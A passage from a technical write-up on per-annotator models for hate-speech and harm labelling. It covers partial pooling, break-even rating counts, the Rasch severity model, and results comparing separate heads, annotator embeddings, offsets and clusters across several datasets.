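| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Partial pooling has no break-even point because the best weight can't do worse than the group prediction (a weight of 0) or the raw offset (a weight of 1). Even one rating helps slightly. By 20 ratings, the raw offset is nearly as good as partial pooling.

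This holds on average, but not for every annotator. With *n* = 4 and normally distributed offsets, the group prediction is still better for annotators within about 0.6 standard deviations of the group average (about 44% of people), because their own ratings add more noise than information. The raw offset is better for the people a per-annotator model is supposed to help most, the 8% or so who are more than 1.7 standard deviations out, because pooling moves their estimates too far towards the group average.

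The guarantee also depends on knowing the variances. As a function of *w*, the error is a parabola with its minimum at *w*\*, so it returns to the group's level at twice the best weight. A large enough overestimate of τ² can push the weight past that point. Suppose the true values are τ² = 0.05 and σ² = 0.95, each annotator has four ratings, and the analyst forgets the noise correction. The variance of the averages is 0.29, and using it as τ² gives a weight of 0.55 instead of the best weight, 0.17. The error is then 1.03, slightly worse than ignoring the annotator.

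Underestimating τ² is safer. It makes the weight too small, which wastes some information, but the resulting estimate is never worse than the group mean, though it can be worse than the raw offset.

Misestimating τ² matters mostly for annotators with few ratings. HS-Brexit has only six annotators, so an estimate of τ² has a relative error of at least about 63%. But each annotator has 896 training ratings, so on the figures above the weight is at least 0.99 whether τ² is 0.2 or 0.1.

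### A head with many weights

An offset moves all of an annotator's ratings up or down by the same amount. A per-annotator head takes a vector of *d* numbers that represent the text, called features, and gives each a separate weight, so it can learn that Dev is lenient about political insults and strict about slurs. This requires estimating more quantities from the same ratings.

To see how the break-even number grows, we replace the offset $b_j$ with a weighted sum of *d* features. We assume that the features are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, that the item mean is still known, and that the noise is the same everywhere. The total variance of the personal part stays at τ², now spread over all *d* features, so the group prediction still has error τ² + σ².

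Fit the *d* weights by ordinary least squares on *n* ratings. If *X* holds the features of the rated items and *x* those of a new item, the errors in the fitted weights add $\sigma^2 x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$ to the squared error. For Gaussian features the average of this is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

provided that *n* is larger than *d* + 1. The head wins when this is smaller than τ²:

$$n > d + 1 + d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

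With σ²/τ² = 4, a head with ten weights needs 11 + 40 = 51 ratings. A head with 768 weights, one for each number in the text vector of the widely used encoder BERT-base, needs 769 + 3,072 = 3,841. Among the harm datasets counted above, only the Gab Hate Corpus reaches that, with an average of about 3,850 training ratings per annotator. The filtered DICES-350 has 280 per annotator, which is enough for ten weights but far too few for 768.

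The term *d* + 1 appears because a head with *d* weights can fit any *d* training ratings exactly, including their noise. It averages out noise only when it has more than *d* ratings to fit.

No one trains heads quite like this, and the usual training methods lower the break-even number. Regularisation pulls weights towards zero by penalising large ones, which extends the effect of partial pooling from one weight to many. Early stopping has a similar effect if the personal weights start near zero, because training first moves them in the directions where the features vary most, and stopping early leaves them near zero in the other directions.

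With the penalty set correctly, a head on these assumptions never loses to the group on average, so 3,841 is no longer a barrier. But avoiding a loss is a low bar. The best penalty recovers at most this share of the personal variance τ²:

$$\frac{n}{n + d\,\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

With 100 ratings and the same variances, the figure is 96% for an offset that can capture all of τ², 71% for a head with ten weights and 3% for a head with 768. The largest head would barely improve predictions, though it would not make them worse.

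Spreading τ² over all directions is the most pessimistic assumption. People's differences over harm probably follow a few themes, such as religion, politics or swearing. The 768 features of a trained encoder are also correlated. Correlation doesn't change the expected error of ordinary least squares as long as no feature is completely redundant, but it does help a regularised head if people differ mainly along the directions in which the features vary most. How far this lowers the break-even number depends on the data and can't be calculated from the formula.

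*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) compares an offset with a full head on tweets that 23 trained annotators labeled for moral content. For each of five moral themes, such as care and fairness, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue, the vice or neither. Each theme has 128,418 ratings, about 5,600 per annotator, and four fifths of them were used for training. A text-only BERT model had a macro F1 of 62.6 on individual ratings, averaged over the themes. Adding one offset per annotator and class, 69 extra numbers, raised it to 66.8. A full head with 771 numbers per annotator reached 72.8.

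So offsets alone accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. The full head did better still, as expected from the formula. Each class has 256 weights and an offset, and with σ²/τ² = 4 the least-squares threshold for these 257 parameters is about 1,290 ratings, well below the roughly 4,500 available. This is only a rough check, because the ratio of 4 is invented and the data are moral labels rather than harm labels.

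Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned offsets with counts of how often each annotator used each label compared with everyone else, and got comparable performance, so a developer can try an offset without training anything new.

### The Rasch model in Measuring Hate Speech

The Measuring Hate Speech project estimates a single severity for each of thousands of annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, set out the method in full. Their faceted Rasch model places comments, questions and annotators on one scale. With the letters changed from the paper's, it is

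$$\log\frac{P_{cqj}(s)}{P_{cqj}(s-1)} = \theta_c - \delta_q - \alpha_j - \kappa_s$$

- The left side is the log-odds that annotator *j*, answering question *q* about comment *c*, picks answer *s* instead of the next milder answer.
- $\theta_c$ is how hateful the comment is.
- $\delta_q$ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people endorse it. It runs from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for a call to genocide.
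- $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity. Its sign is the reverse of the offset $b_j$ above. The word comes from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks, so an annotator with a high $\alpha_j$ flags less.
- $\kappa_s$ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer *s* on the question's scale.

The question "Is this hate speech?" has a difficulty of 0.86. The project scores it as yes or no, which removes the last term. The table below uses Kennedy and colleagues' published scores for three example comments. We invented the three annotators, and the middle one has average severity.

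| Comment | Score $\theta_c$ | Flags readily (α = −1) | Average (α = 0) | Flags reluctantly (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a group to be deported or killed | 2.69 | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Dismissive remark about an ethnic group | 0.90 | 74% | 51% | 28% |
| Supportive remark | −2.99 | 5% | 2% | 1% |

**Linking the annotators.** The severity estimates depend on the shared reference comments. If two groups of people had rated entirely different comments, and the second group's ratings were 0.2 lower on average, no amount of such data could show whether that group was more lenient or its comments were milder. Raising the item means of all the second group's comments by 0.2 and lowering all its annotators' offsets by 0.2 would leave every predicted rating unchanged.

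Kennedy and colleagues report 500 to 1,200 ratings for each reference comment, so the positions of these comments on the scale are well established. An annotator's answers on their six reference comments show their severity, or how readily they flag comments of known hatefulness. Given that estimate, their other 20 ratings help to place the ordinary comments on the scale, which improves the estimates for the other people who rated those comments. The software estimates all of this in a single fit. Kennedy and colleagues also checked that no group of annotators was disconnected from the rest. Any two points in the network of annotators and comments were at most six steps apart, and 3.6 on average.

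Without such comments, a text model can partly replace the link by assigning similar item means to similar texts. Ren and colleagues rely on this because some of their annotators labeled no tweets in common. It works less well if each group of annotators saw a different topic, because the model can then attribute a group's leniency to the topic.

Asking ten questions about each comment helps because an answer is most informative about an annotator when it could go either way. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of a yes, the information about the annotator's severity is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. On the comment that scores 2.69, an average annotator has an 86% chance of answering yes to the hate speech question, which gives an information value of 0.12. The chance is 40% for the much harder genocide question, which gives a value of 0.24. A single question gives almost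 no information on comments far from its difficulty, but ten questions of graded difficulty usually include one that is close.

An annotator's ten answers about a comment are still far from ten independent ratings, because someone who misreads a joke as a threat will get several answers wrong at once. The questionnaire also skipped most questions if the annotator saw no identity group in the comment. Most often, an annotator saw a group in 19 of the 26 comments and so gave about 200 answers instead of 260.

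Researchers on exam marking call part of this dependence a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences their answers to separate questions. Eckes and Jin (2022) distinguish this effect from the correlation that arises because the questions themselves are related.

The faceted Rasch model treats all answers as independent once its terms are fixed, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are. Patz and colleagues criticise these models for this in exams where several examiners mark the same answer. *The Rater Bundle Model* (Wilson and Hoskens, 2001) found that ignoring the dependence between ratings of the same response leads to underestimating error and overestimating reliability. Molenaar et al. (2021) point out that adding a severity term doesn't remove the problem, because the term accounts for differences between raters but not for this dependence.

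Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their severity estimates. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated severity that reflects real differences between people, and it plays the same role as the partial pooling weight *w*\*. If we take this figure at face value, noise makes up only 6% of the variation after 26 comments, and the break-even number is 26 × 0.06/0.94, or fewer than two comments.

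That estimate is too optimistic. Suppose that, after accounting for the comment and the annotator, the errors in one person's ten answers about a comment still have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of their average is then 5.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Noise accounts for 33% of the variation (a reliability of 0.67), and break-even moves to about 13 comments. The value of 0.5 is invented. The published correlations between questions can't replace it, because they also reflect how hateful the comments are. Whether break-even is closer to 2 comments or 13 matters for planning a study, and it depends on a correlation that the reported reliability leaves out.

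*Assessing the size of halo effects in performance based tests* (2007) expresses such inflation as how much longer a test would have to be to actually reach the reported reliability. In this example, it would have to be 7.7 times as long, with about 200 comments instead of 26. Kennedy and colleagues recognise the problem and list Wilson and Hoskens's model as a future improvement.

Their quality filters also affect the two variances. They kept 7,619 of the 11,143 annotators, dropping people whose answers were more erratic than the model allows, which lowers σ², and people with extreme estimated severity, which lowers τ². The ratio could rise or fall, so a break-even number computed from the filtered data may not apply to the unfiltered public.

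Kennedy and colleagues also use severity as an input to a text classifier. They give a neural network each comment along with the annotator's estimated severity, and train it to predict that annotator's answers. This makes it a per-annotator model with one number per person. They evaluate the network on how well it recovers a comment's score with annotator severity removed, so their results don't show how much that number improves predictions for individuals.

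### Language models on the same scale

In 2026 Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch model to place language models among the human annotators. They had nine models answer the ten questions about the 70 reference comments. They then estimated each model's severity and the answer thresholds, keeping the comment scores and question difficulties fixed at the values from the human annotators' data. Fixing these values lets a researcher add a rater without refitting everyone else.

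All nine models had lower severity than the median human annotator, which on this scale means that they flag comments more readily. Severity also differed between models. For example, it was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B.

Sachdeva and Boudol's tests of whether one severity per model is enough are more useful for the break-even question. They added a separate correction for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the hate speech question than their overall severity implied, and generally less likely to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

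They then had the models rate 5,990 comments and added a correction for the group that each comment targeted. Of 126 such corrections, 82 were statistically significant. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the comments' severity implied, while comments about gay people generally had to be more hateful before a model flagged them. With thousands of comments, even small differences become significant, so the count of 82 is little evidence of how large the differences are. The results do show that a single number can fail to describe a rater even with plenty of data to estimate it.

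A rater's severity also depends on the questionnaire. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, severity rose significantly in four of the nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose by about 0.6, from −0.76 to roughly GPT-5.4's severity under the original order. People may not shift as much, but a developer who changes the rating form between two rounds of collection shouldn't assume that the old offsets still apply.

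### What one offset misses

An offset changes a yes-or-no prediction only if the comment is near the threshold. In the table of three comments above, the reluctant and the ready annotator differ by two units of severity, but their predicted labels differ only for the middle comment. The other two comments stay on the same side of 50% for everyone.

Suppose a text model's log-odds of harm are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5. The predicted label for an annotator with an offset of 1 then differs from the average annotator's on about 16% of comments. With an offset of 0.5, it differs on about 8%. Any small improvement in a predicted probability reduces squared error, but it changes F1 only if it flips the predicted label. A model can therefore pass the break-even point calculated here with hardly any gain in F1.

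An offset also can't represent someone who is strict about some things and lenient about others. If Dev rates political insults 0.4 below average and slurs 0.4 above, and sees equally many of each, his offset is zero. More ratings would only make that estimate of zero more precise. In the formula, his differences count as noise, so they raise σ² and make personal modelling look less worthwhile than it is.

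Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning, and *Rater effects* defines it as harshness that varies with an identifiable aspect of the situation, such as a subgroup or the type of task. For example, Ren and colleagues found two annotators with similar offsets for care, both favouring the vice label and avoiding the virtue label. For fairness, one favoured "neither" and gave fewer virtue labels, while the other did the reverse.

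One remedy is to fit a separate offset for each target. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) does this for eight social groups by fitting a Rasch model to the comments that mention each group, which gives every participant eight scores instead of one. If raw offsets break even at four ratings each, eight of them need 32 ratings spread evenly over the groups, more than the 26 comments that each Measuring Hate Speech annotator rated. Partial pooling helps when ratings are scarce by pulling each group-specific offset towards the person's overall offset, so someone who has rated only two comments about Muslims gets a prediction based mostly on how they rate everything else.

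## Choosing between separate heads and annotator embeddings

The offset and the full head are the two ends of a range, and researchers have published at least half a dozen other ways to give a classifier parameters for each annotator. The designs differ in how many parameters they use, but for an annotator with few ratings, that matters less than what the model predicts while those parameters are still close to their starting values. Some designs start from the group's prediction, while others start with nearly random weights for each annotator.

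The parameter counts below assume two classes, "harmful" and "not harmful", and an encoder that turns each text into 768 features, as BERT-base does.

### Separate heads

In the model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, each annotator's head is a linear layer on top of BERT-base. For each of the two classes, it computes a score as a weighted sum of the 768 features plus a constant, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each annotator's head therefore has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters.

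Most cells of the rating matrix are empty, so the training loss simply skips them:

$$L = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{rated}} -\log p_{ij}(y_{ij})$$

Here $p_{ij}(y_{ij})$ is the probability that annotator *j*'s head assigns to the rating they gave item *i*. For the small matrix of four comments and five annotators, the sum has 12 terms. The encoder learns from all of them, while Ana's head learns from four and Emil's from only one.

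Emil therefore benefits from a well-trained encoder, but his head starts with random weights and his single rating barely changes them. With the encoder held fixed, each rating moves a head's weights only along the feature vector of the rated text. Someone with 18 ratings can therefore move the weights in at most 18 of 768 directions, and they keep their random starting values in the rest. Fine-tuning the encoder loosens this limit slightly, because a text's features change during training. The break-even calculation above was more favorable to heads because it assumed that the group's prediction was known and the head had to learn only how one person differs from it. In practice, a head has to learn the whole mapping from features to "harmful" from that person's ratings.

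Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three versions on the Gab Hate Corpus. This was the result that made separate heads the standard design.

| Model | F1 on individual ratings | F1 on majority labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete BERT model for each annotator | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158 |
| Shared encoder, one sigmoid output per annotator | 60.7 | 56.9 | 23 |
| Shared encoder, separate heads | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22 |
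| Majority-label model | – | 57.3 | 21 |

Sharing the encoder cut training time by a factor of seven and improved the predictions. Separate heads also beat sigmoid outputs by 2.5 points, which is harder to explain. A sigmoid output has only 769 parameters, but it can represent exactly the same predictions as a separate head, because a two-class softmax depends only on the difference between its two scores. The gap must therefore come from how the models trained, not from the extra parameters.

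Separate heads take little extra computation. Using 18 heads added less than two minutes to the training time, and heads for all 819 annotators of MD-Agreement would have 1.26 million parameters, about 1% as many as BERT-base. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worry that thousands of heads would take too much computation, but in a crowdsourced dataset, a shortage of ratings becomes a problem long before computation does.

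The shortage was already visible in GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 people labeled for emotions. In the training data, 29 of them had fewer than 1,000 ratings and six had fewer than 100. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of cases, so 100 ratings contain one or two positive examples on average, and some heads had none. When all annotators were included, the model with separate heads predicted majority labels better than the majority-label model for two of six emotions. This rose to four when only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 ratings were included, although the two models' scores still largely overlapped between runs. Excluding annotators isn't an option if the model has to predict their ratings.

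### Annotator embeddings

Sarumi and colleagues add a user token for each annotator to the encoder's vocabulary and append it to the text. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, initialized randomly, that passes through the encoder together with the words. The model can therefore in principle learn that a particular annotator is lenient about political insults but strict about slurs. The rest of the model is trained on ratings from all the annotators. If an annotator has few ratings, their token stays near its random starting value, which adds noise to the prediction learned from the group but doesn't replace it.

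The token that represents an annotator has to be a new one. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, wrote the annotator's ID into the input as ordinary text, and BERT-base's accuracy on MD-Agreement fell from 75.1% to 64.8%. This is probably because the encoder splits an ID number into pieces that also occur in other people's IDs. The result supports Fleisig and colleagues' suspicion that their own model made poor use of IDs for this reason.

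**AART.** The embedding model of Mokhberian and colleagues, called Annotator Aware Representations for Texts, also learns 768 numbers per annotator, but adds them after the encoder has finished. If *e*(*x*) is the text's vector and *f*(*a*) the annotator's, the output layer receives their sum. Provided that this layer is linear, as the paper's description implies, the class scores are

$$W\big(e(x) + f(a)\big) + b = We(x) + b + Wf(a)$$

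The last term is a constant for each class, whatever the text, and with two classes only the difference between the constants matters. The 768 numbers therefore act on the prediction as a single offset, so the model can't represent Dev as lenient about one kind of comment and strict about another. Mokhberian and colleagues don't point this out, but it may be why the model performs well for annotators with few ratings, because it has very little to learn about each of them.

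The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f(a_j)\rVert_2 + \gamma \sum_{j,j'} L_C(j,j')$$

$L_{CE}$ is the loss over the available ratings, as for separate heads, and the researcher sets the weights λ and γ. The middle term, an L2 penalty, pulls each annotator's vector towards zero, where the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Each rating adds a term to $L_{CE}$, but each annotator adds only one penalty term, so the penalty matters less as an annotator's ratings accumulate. This resembles partial pooling, with Emil staying close to the group and Ana moving further from it.

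The last part is a contrastive loss, which compares annotators who rated the same item. For two people *j* and *j*′ who gave it the same rating, it is

$$L_C(j,j') = -\log \frac{\exp(-\lVert f_j - f_{j'}\rVert^2 / T)}{\sum_{k \in N_j \cup \{j'\}} \exp(-\lVert f_j - f_k\rVert^2 / T)}$$

where $N_j$ is the set of people who disagreed with *j*, $f_j$ is short for $f(a_j)$ and *T* is a constant. On comment 1, Ana agrees with Ben and disagrees with Dev and Emil. If all three are at a squared distance of 1 from her and *T* is 1, the loss for Ana and Ben is log 3, or 1.10. If Dev and Emil move to a squared distance of 4, it falls to 0.09. An annotator with 18 ratings on tweets that four others also rated takes part in 72 such comparisons, so in theory the term should help sparse annotators most.

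In practice it made little difference on two datasets. With and without it, annotator-level F1 was 69.7 and 69.6 on MD-Agreement, and 71.1 and 71.6 on a set of tweets that 334 people rated for toxicity. It helped on a corpus of ironic posts and replies, raising F1 from 56.5 to 59.7. Training without it was unstable on that corpus, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between runs.

Mokhberian and colleagues also added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority's rating and eight who always gave a different one. The learned vectors clearly separated the two groups. This is weak evidence that the model can predict the ratings of people who disagree with the majority, because the contrastive loss pushes the vectors of people who disagree apart whether or not the predictions improve. A single offset also cannot reproduce a person who reverses every judgement.

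**Learned vectors and label shares.** Deng and colleagues compare two kinds of vector. One, the annotator embedding, is again 768 learned numbers per person. The model multiplies it by a weight computed from both the text and the annotator, then adds the result to the encoder's input. The embedding's influence can therefore vary from text to text.

Their annotation embedding has no parameters learned for each annotator. The model learns one vector for each label and averages these vectors over the annotator's ratings. If Dev rated 30% of his items harmful, his vector is 0.3 times the "harmful" vector plus 0.7 times the "not harmful" vector. With two labels, an annotator's vector reflects only how often they rate items harmful, so all annotators lie on a straight line between the two label vectors. Deng and colleagues plotted these vectors for MD-Agreement and found that the annotators lay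 along a spectrum, which they suggest may reflect political beliefs, but the formula would place annotators along a line whatever they believed.

During training, the average leaves out the rating that the model is predicting. Emil has only one rating, so nothing is left to average. For someone with a few ratings, the average can reveal the omitted one. Suppose a person rated two of five items harmful. When the current item is one of those two, they rated one of the other four harmful, or 25%. Otherwise the share is 50%. A model that also has a learned vector for this person could learn that 25% means "harmful", which is useless on new items, where the share is always 40%. Anyone who combines the two embeddings should check for this.

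On MD-Agreement, label shares worked better than learned vectors. Deng and colleagues tried six encoders, and label shares raised accuracy over the text-only model with all six, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Learned vectors raised it with two and lowered it with four. Larger versions of the same encoders gained little or nothing.

The gains were far larger on a sentiment dataset in which 1,481 people each rated an average of 41 texts on a five-step scale. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 60.2% with learned vectors, 62.9% with label shares and 64.6% with both. Annotators had fewer ratings on average than in MD-Agreement, so *n* alone can't explain the gains. Differences between people also matter, as in the break-even formula, and people can differ in more ways on a five-step scale than on a two-step one.

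Sarumi and colleagues use a composite embedding to try to give the user token a better starting value. They encode every text that an annotator rated, average the "harmful" and "not harmful" texts separately, and join the two averages into one vector of 768 numbers. Training then adjusts this vector like any other token. An annotator with few ratings gets a starting point based on all of them, but it also reflects which texts they happened to receive, so the vector for someone who rated only election tweets is mostly about elections.

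On harm datasets, the composite embedding did no better than a text-only model with no annotator information. Its F1 was 68.2 versus 68.5 on the Gab Hate Corpus, and 73.1 versus 73.0 on MD-Agreement. This is odd because a randomly initialized user token of the same size gained eight points on the Gab corpus. One possible reason is that averages over thousands of posts are nearly the same for every annotator, so the model can't distinguish annotators at the start of training, whereas random tokens are distinct from the start.

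*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) represents each annotator with ten numbers. They come from collaborative topic regression, a method from recommender systems that finds topics in a collection of texts and estimates each user's preference for them. Applied to hate speech, the numbers describe how sensitive an annotator is to each topic. This captures more than an offset can and takes far fewer numbers than a full embedding. But the paper uses datasets with six and 20 annotators, and its model predicts the merged label of the people who rated an item, so it is still unknown how well this works for individual annotators with few ratings.

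### Offsets, smaller heads and clusters

Ren and colleagues' two annotator layers, whose scores on moral labels appeared above, are at opposite ends of the range. For each annotator, the bias-only layer adds one number per class to the scores of a shared output layer. A penalty keeps the average of these numbers across annotators at zero, so that the shared layer describes the group. The penalty doesn't shrink individual annotators' numbers, so protection for annotators with few ratings depends on the general weight decay, which penalises all large parameters.

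Their linear layer is a full head, but a smaller one, because a shared layer first compresses the 768 features to 256. With two classes, each annotator would need 514 parameters instead of 1,538. The model with this linear layer improved most over the text-only model on purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0 points), two of the three themes on which annotators agreed least. It improved by only 5.2 points on fairness.

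When Ren and colleagues averaged all 23 heads' predictions for each tweet, the results agreed with the majority labels much less than those of a BERT model trained on those labels. The offsets did about as well as the BERT model. Ren and colleagues attribute the heads' lower agreement to predictions on topics that their annotators had never come across. An offset only shifts the group's prediction, so the result is still sensible on an unfamiliar topic. Heads are therefore risky when each annotator worked on one topic, even with thousands of ratings per person.

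Several annotators can also share a head, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested for future work. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have rated, corrected for chance, and uses a clustering algorithm to group those who tend to agree. Within each cluster, a majority vote sets each item's label, and the model learns one head per cluster.

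On the Gab Hate Corpus, grouping the 18 annotators into three clusters gives each head an average of about 29,000 ratings before merging, instead of 4,807, but everyone in a cluster then gets the same prediction. The number of clusters has little to do with how many distinct groups of opinion exist, because Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of ratings on any item. Clusters can also have very different numbers of labels. In their Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 11 annotators formed clusters with 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 labels.

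The results on hate speech are mixed. Belay and colleagues compared heads for clusters of annotators with heads for individual annotators on six datasets. Clusters did better on three (English, Amharic and Oromo) and worse on three (Igbo, Somali and Tigrinya). On the English data, the Gab Hate Corpus, the F1 was 73.6 for clusters and 71.9 for individuals, but the figure for individuals comes from an earlier paper by other researchers. The majority-label model scored only 47.4, which looks like a failed baseline, since a classifier that never predicted hate would score 47.5 (about 91% of the posts are not hateful).

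All of these scores measure agreement with the majority label, so they don't show how well a cluster's head predicts the individual ratings of its members. The method also needs pairs of annotators who rated some of the same items. In the Gab corpus a pair shares about 615 posts, but in MD-Agreement at least two thirds of pairs share none. Clustering by agreement is therefore hardest where annotators have few ratings of their own and the model needs to learn from other annotators' ratings as well.

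The table compares the designs. "Acting as 1" means that only one combination of the numbers affects the prediction.

| Design | Numbers learned per annotator | Can the adjustment depend on the text? | Prediction with very few ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate head | 1,538 | Yes | Close to random |
| Head on 256 compressed features | 514 | Yes | Close to random |
| User token | 768 | Yes | Group's prediction, disturbed by a random vector |
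| AART vector | 768, acting as 1 | No | Close to the group's |
| Learned vector with a text-based weight | 768 | Yes | Group's prediction, disturbed by a random vector |
| Label shares | 0 | Yes | Shifted by a noisy flagging rate |
| Composite embedding | 768 | Yes | Depends on which few texts the person rated |
| Bias-only layer | 2, acting as 1 | No | Close to the group's |
| Cluster head | 1,538 per cluster | Yes | The cluster's prediction |

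### Results for known annotators

Sarumi and colleagues ran the widest comparison. The table shows macro F1 on individual ratings for their five datasets about harmful language. In the ArMIS dataset, a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man rated 943 Arabic tweets for misogyny and sexism.

| Model | Gab Hate Corpus | MD-Agreement | HS-Brexit | ConvAbuse | ArMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
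| Text-only | 68.5 | 73.0 | 68.6 | 85.9 | 61.7 |
| Separate heads | 70.5 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 56.6 |
| Composite embedding | 68.2 | 73.1 | 67.6 | 85.8 | 61.4 |
| User token | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 88.5 | 62.1 |
| Composite and user token | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 62.5 |

The user token beat separate heads on all five datasets. A lack of ratings per head doesn't explain the pattern, because the heads trailed by about six points on the Gab corpus and ConvAbuse, where the average annotator has more than 1,000 training ratings, and by only two points on MD-Agreement, where most annotators have very few. On ConvAbuse, the heads did worse than even the text-only model.

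Something else must have limited the heads' performance. The heads ran on BERT-base, while the other models used an encoder trained specifically to represent whole sentences. The comparison between heads and tokens is therefore also a comparison between encoders.

The original results on the Gab corpus suggest that heads can do much better. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported an F1 of 63.2 for heads, which must be for the hate class alone. They give their majority-label model a precision of 49.5% and a recall of 68.8%, and in a task with two classes, macro-averaged precision and recall always fall on the same side of 50%. Their score therefore can't be compared directly with the macro F1 of 70.5 that Sarumi and colleagues report for their own version, which they say outperforms the original. The "not hate" class is far easier, and if about a tenth of the ratings are "hate", the original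 precision and recall for heads correspond to a macro F1 of nearly 80. That is higher than any score in the table for this corpus, including the user token's. The two papers split the data differently, so this doesn't prove that heads are better, but it makes the user token's six-point lead poor evidence against heads when annotators have thousands of ratings.

The evidence against separate heads is stronger for annotators with few ratings. On MD-Agreement, separate heads scored higher than the majority-label model on pooled F1 but lower on annotator-level F1, while AART scored highest on both. Undertrained heads for annotators with few ratings would explain this pattern.

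Mokhberian and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing accuracy for the quarter of annotators with the fewest ratings and for everyone else.

| Gap in accuracy between sparse and other annotators | Majority-label model | Separate heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement (60 ratings per annotator, standard deviation 131) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Toxicity (35, standard deviation 51) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
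| Irony (192, standard deviation 27) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On MD-Agreement, the gap for heads is more than twice the gap for AART, and the difference is large compared with the variation between runs. The irony data is a useful control because nearly every annotator rated around 200 texts, so hardly any have few ratings. The gap for heads disappears there. The toxicity results are in the same direction as those on MD-Agreement but vary too much between runs to add much evidence.

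Mokhberian and colleagues describe AART as fairer to sparse annotators than both alternatives, but on MD-Agreement the majority-label model has the smallest gap. That model predicts the same label for everyone, so it has no personal parameters to undertrain, and its small gap doesn't necessarily mean that it predicts either group's labels well. When Mokhberian and colleagues instead compared annotators who often disagree with the majority to everyone else, the gap on MD-Agreement was 0.14 for the majority-label model and 0.07 for both AART and the heads.

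Sarumi and colleagues report that teams in a 2023 shared task on learning from disagreement encountered the same limit. One team found separate heads workable for HS-Brexit, which has six annotators, and ArMIS, which has three, but unsuitable for MD-Agreement, which has 819.

AART and the user token reached almost the same pooled score on MD-Agreement, 77.4 and 77.7, though the comparison is rough because their encoders and data splits differ. AART seems to use just one effective number per person, whereas the user token can react to the text. The small difference in scores may mean that most of what these models learn about MD-Agreement's annotators is how readily each one flags tweets.

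Embeddings don't always help. On ArMIS, the user token improved the score by only 0.4 points over the text-only model. The test set has about 94 tweets with three ratings each, so chance could move the score by about three points and hide a small benefit. A large benefit is still possible on a small dataset, since the token added nine points on HS-Brexit, which has only slightly more tweets.

On irony, AART's annotator-level F1 was 59.7, compared with 58.6 for the majority-label model and 57.3 for heads. The majority-label score varied by almost two points between runs. The gap in accuracy between frequent dissenters and other annotators only fell from 0.14 to 0.12. The annotators had nearly 200 ratings each, so sparsity wasn't the problem. If the encoder recognises irony poorly, information about the annotator doesn't help much. This matches the break-even formula, in which errors by the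 text model raise the number of ratings that a personal model needs.

### A rule for choosing

The median number of ratings per annotator should come first in the decision. The boundaries in the table are rough.

| Training ratings for the median annotator | Typical dataset | Start with | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few dozen | MD-Agreement, Measuring Hate Speech | An offset with partial pooling, or label shares | A penalised annotator embedding |
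| From there to several hundred | DICES-350, ArMIS | A user token or a penalised embedding | An offset |
| A thousand or more | Gab Hate Corpus, ConvAbuse | A user token | Separate heads on the same encoder |

A per-annotator offset belongs in every comparison, since it is very easy to add and shows how much of the gain comes from annotators' severity alone. If a larger model can't beat it, the extra parameters are fitting noise.

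The number of annotators matters mainly because a dataset with hundreds of them nearly always has many who rated very little, which rules out separate heads. With up to a few dozen annotators who each rated thousands of items, separate heads are feasible and worth testing, provided that each person rated the full range of topics. Clusters are a fallback when a moderate number of annotators rated many of the same items and a prediction for the cluster is good enough.

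Sarumi and colleagues recommend the user token when agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.4, and adding the composite embedding when it is above 0.5. The evidence for adding the composite embedding is thin. Only three of their seven datasets have an alpha above 0.5. On two of these, ConvAbuse and ArMIS, it added 0.1 and 0.4 points to the user token, both too little to matter. It added 1.9 points on the third, the Reddit verdicts, but those annotators also had the fewest ratings in the study, 46.5 on average, so the gain could come from sparse ratings instead of high agreement.

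Alpha is more useful for estimating the possible gain than for choosing a design. The user token tended to help more where alpha was lower, though the pattern is loose. It added eight or nine points on the Gab corpus and HS-Brexit, where alpha is 0.25 and 0.35, but only 2.6 on ConvAbuse, where alpha is 0.65. However, it added 5.2 points on the Reddit verdicts, where alpha is 0.58, and just 1.6 on GoEmotions, where alpha is 0.27. One reason for these exceptions may be that alpha also reflects careless rating.

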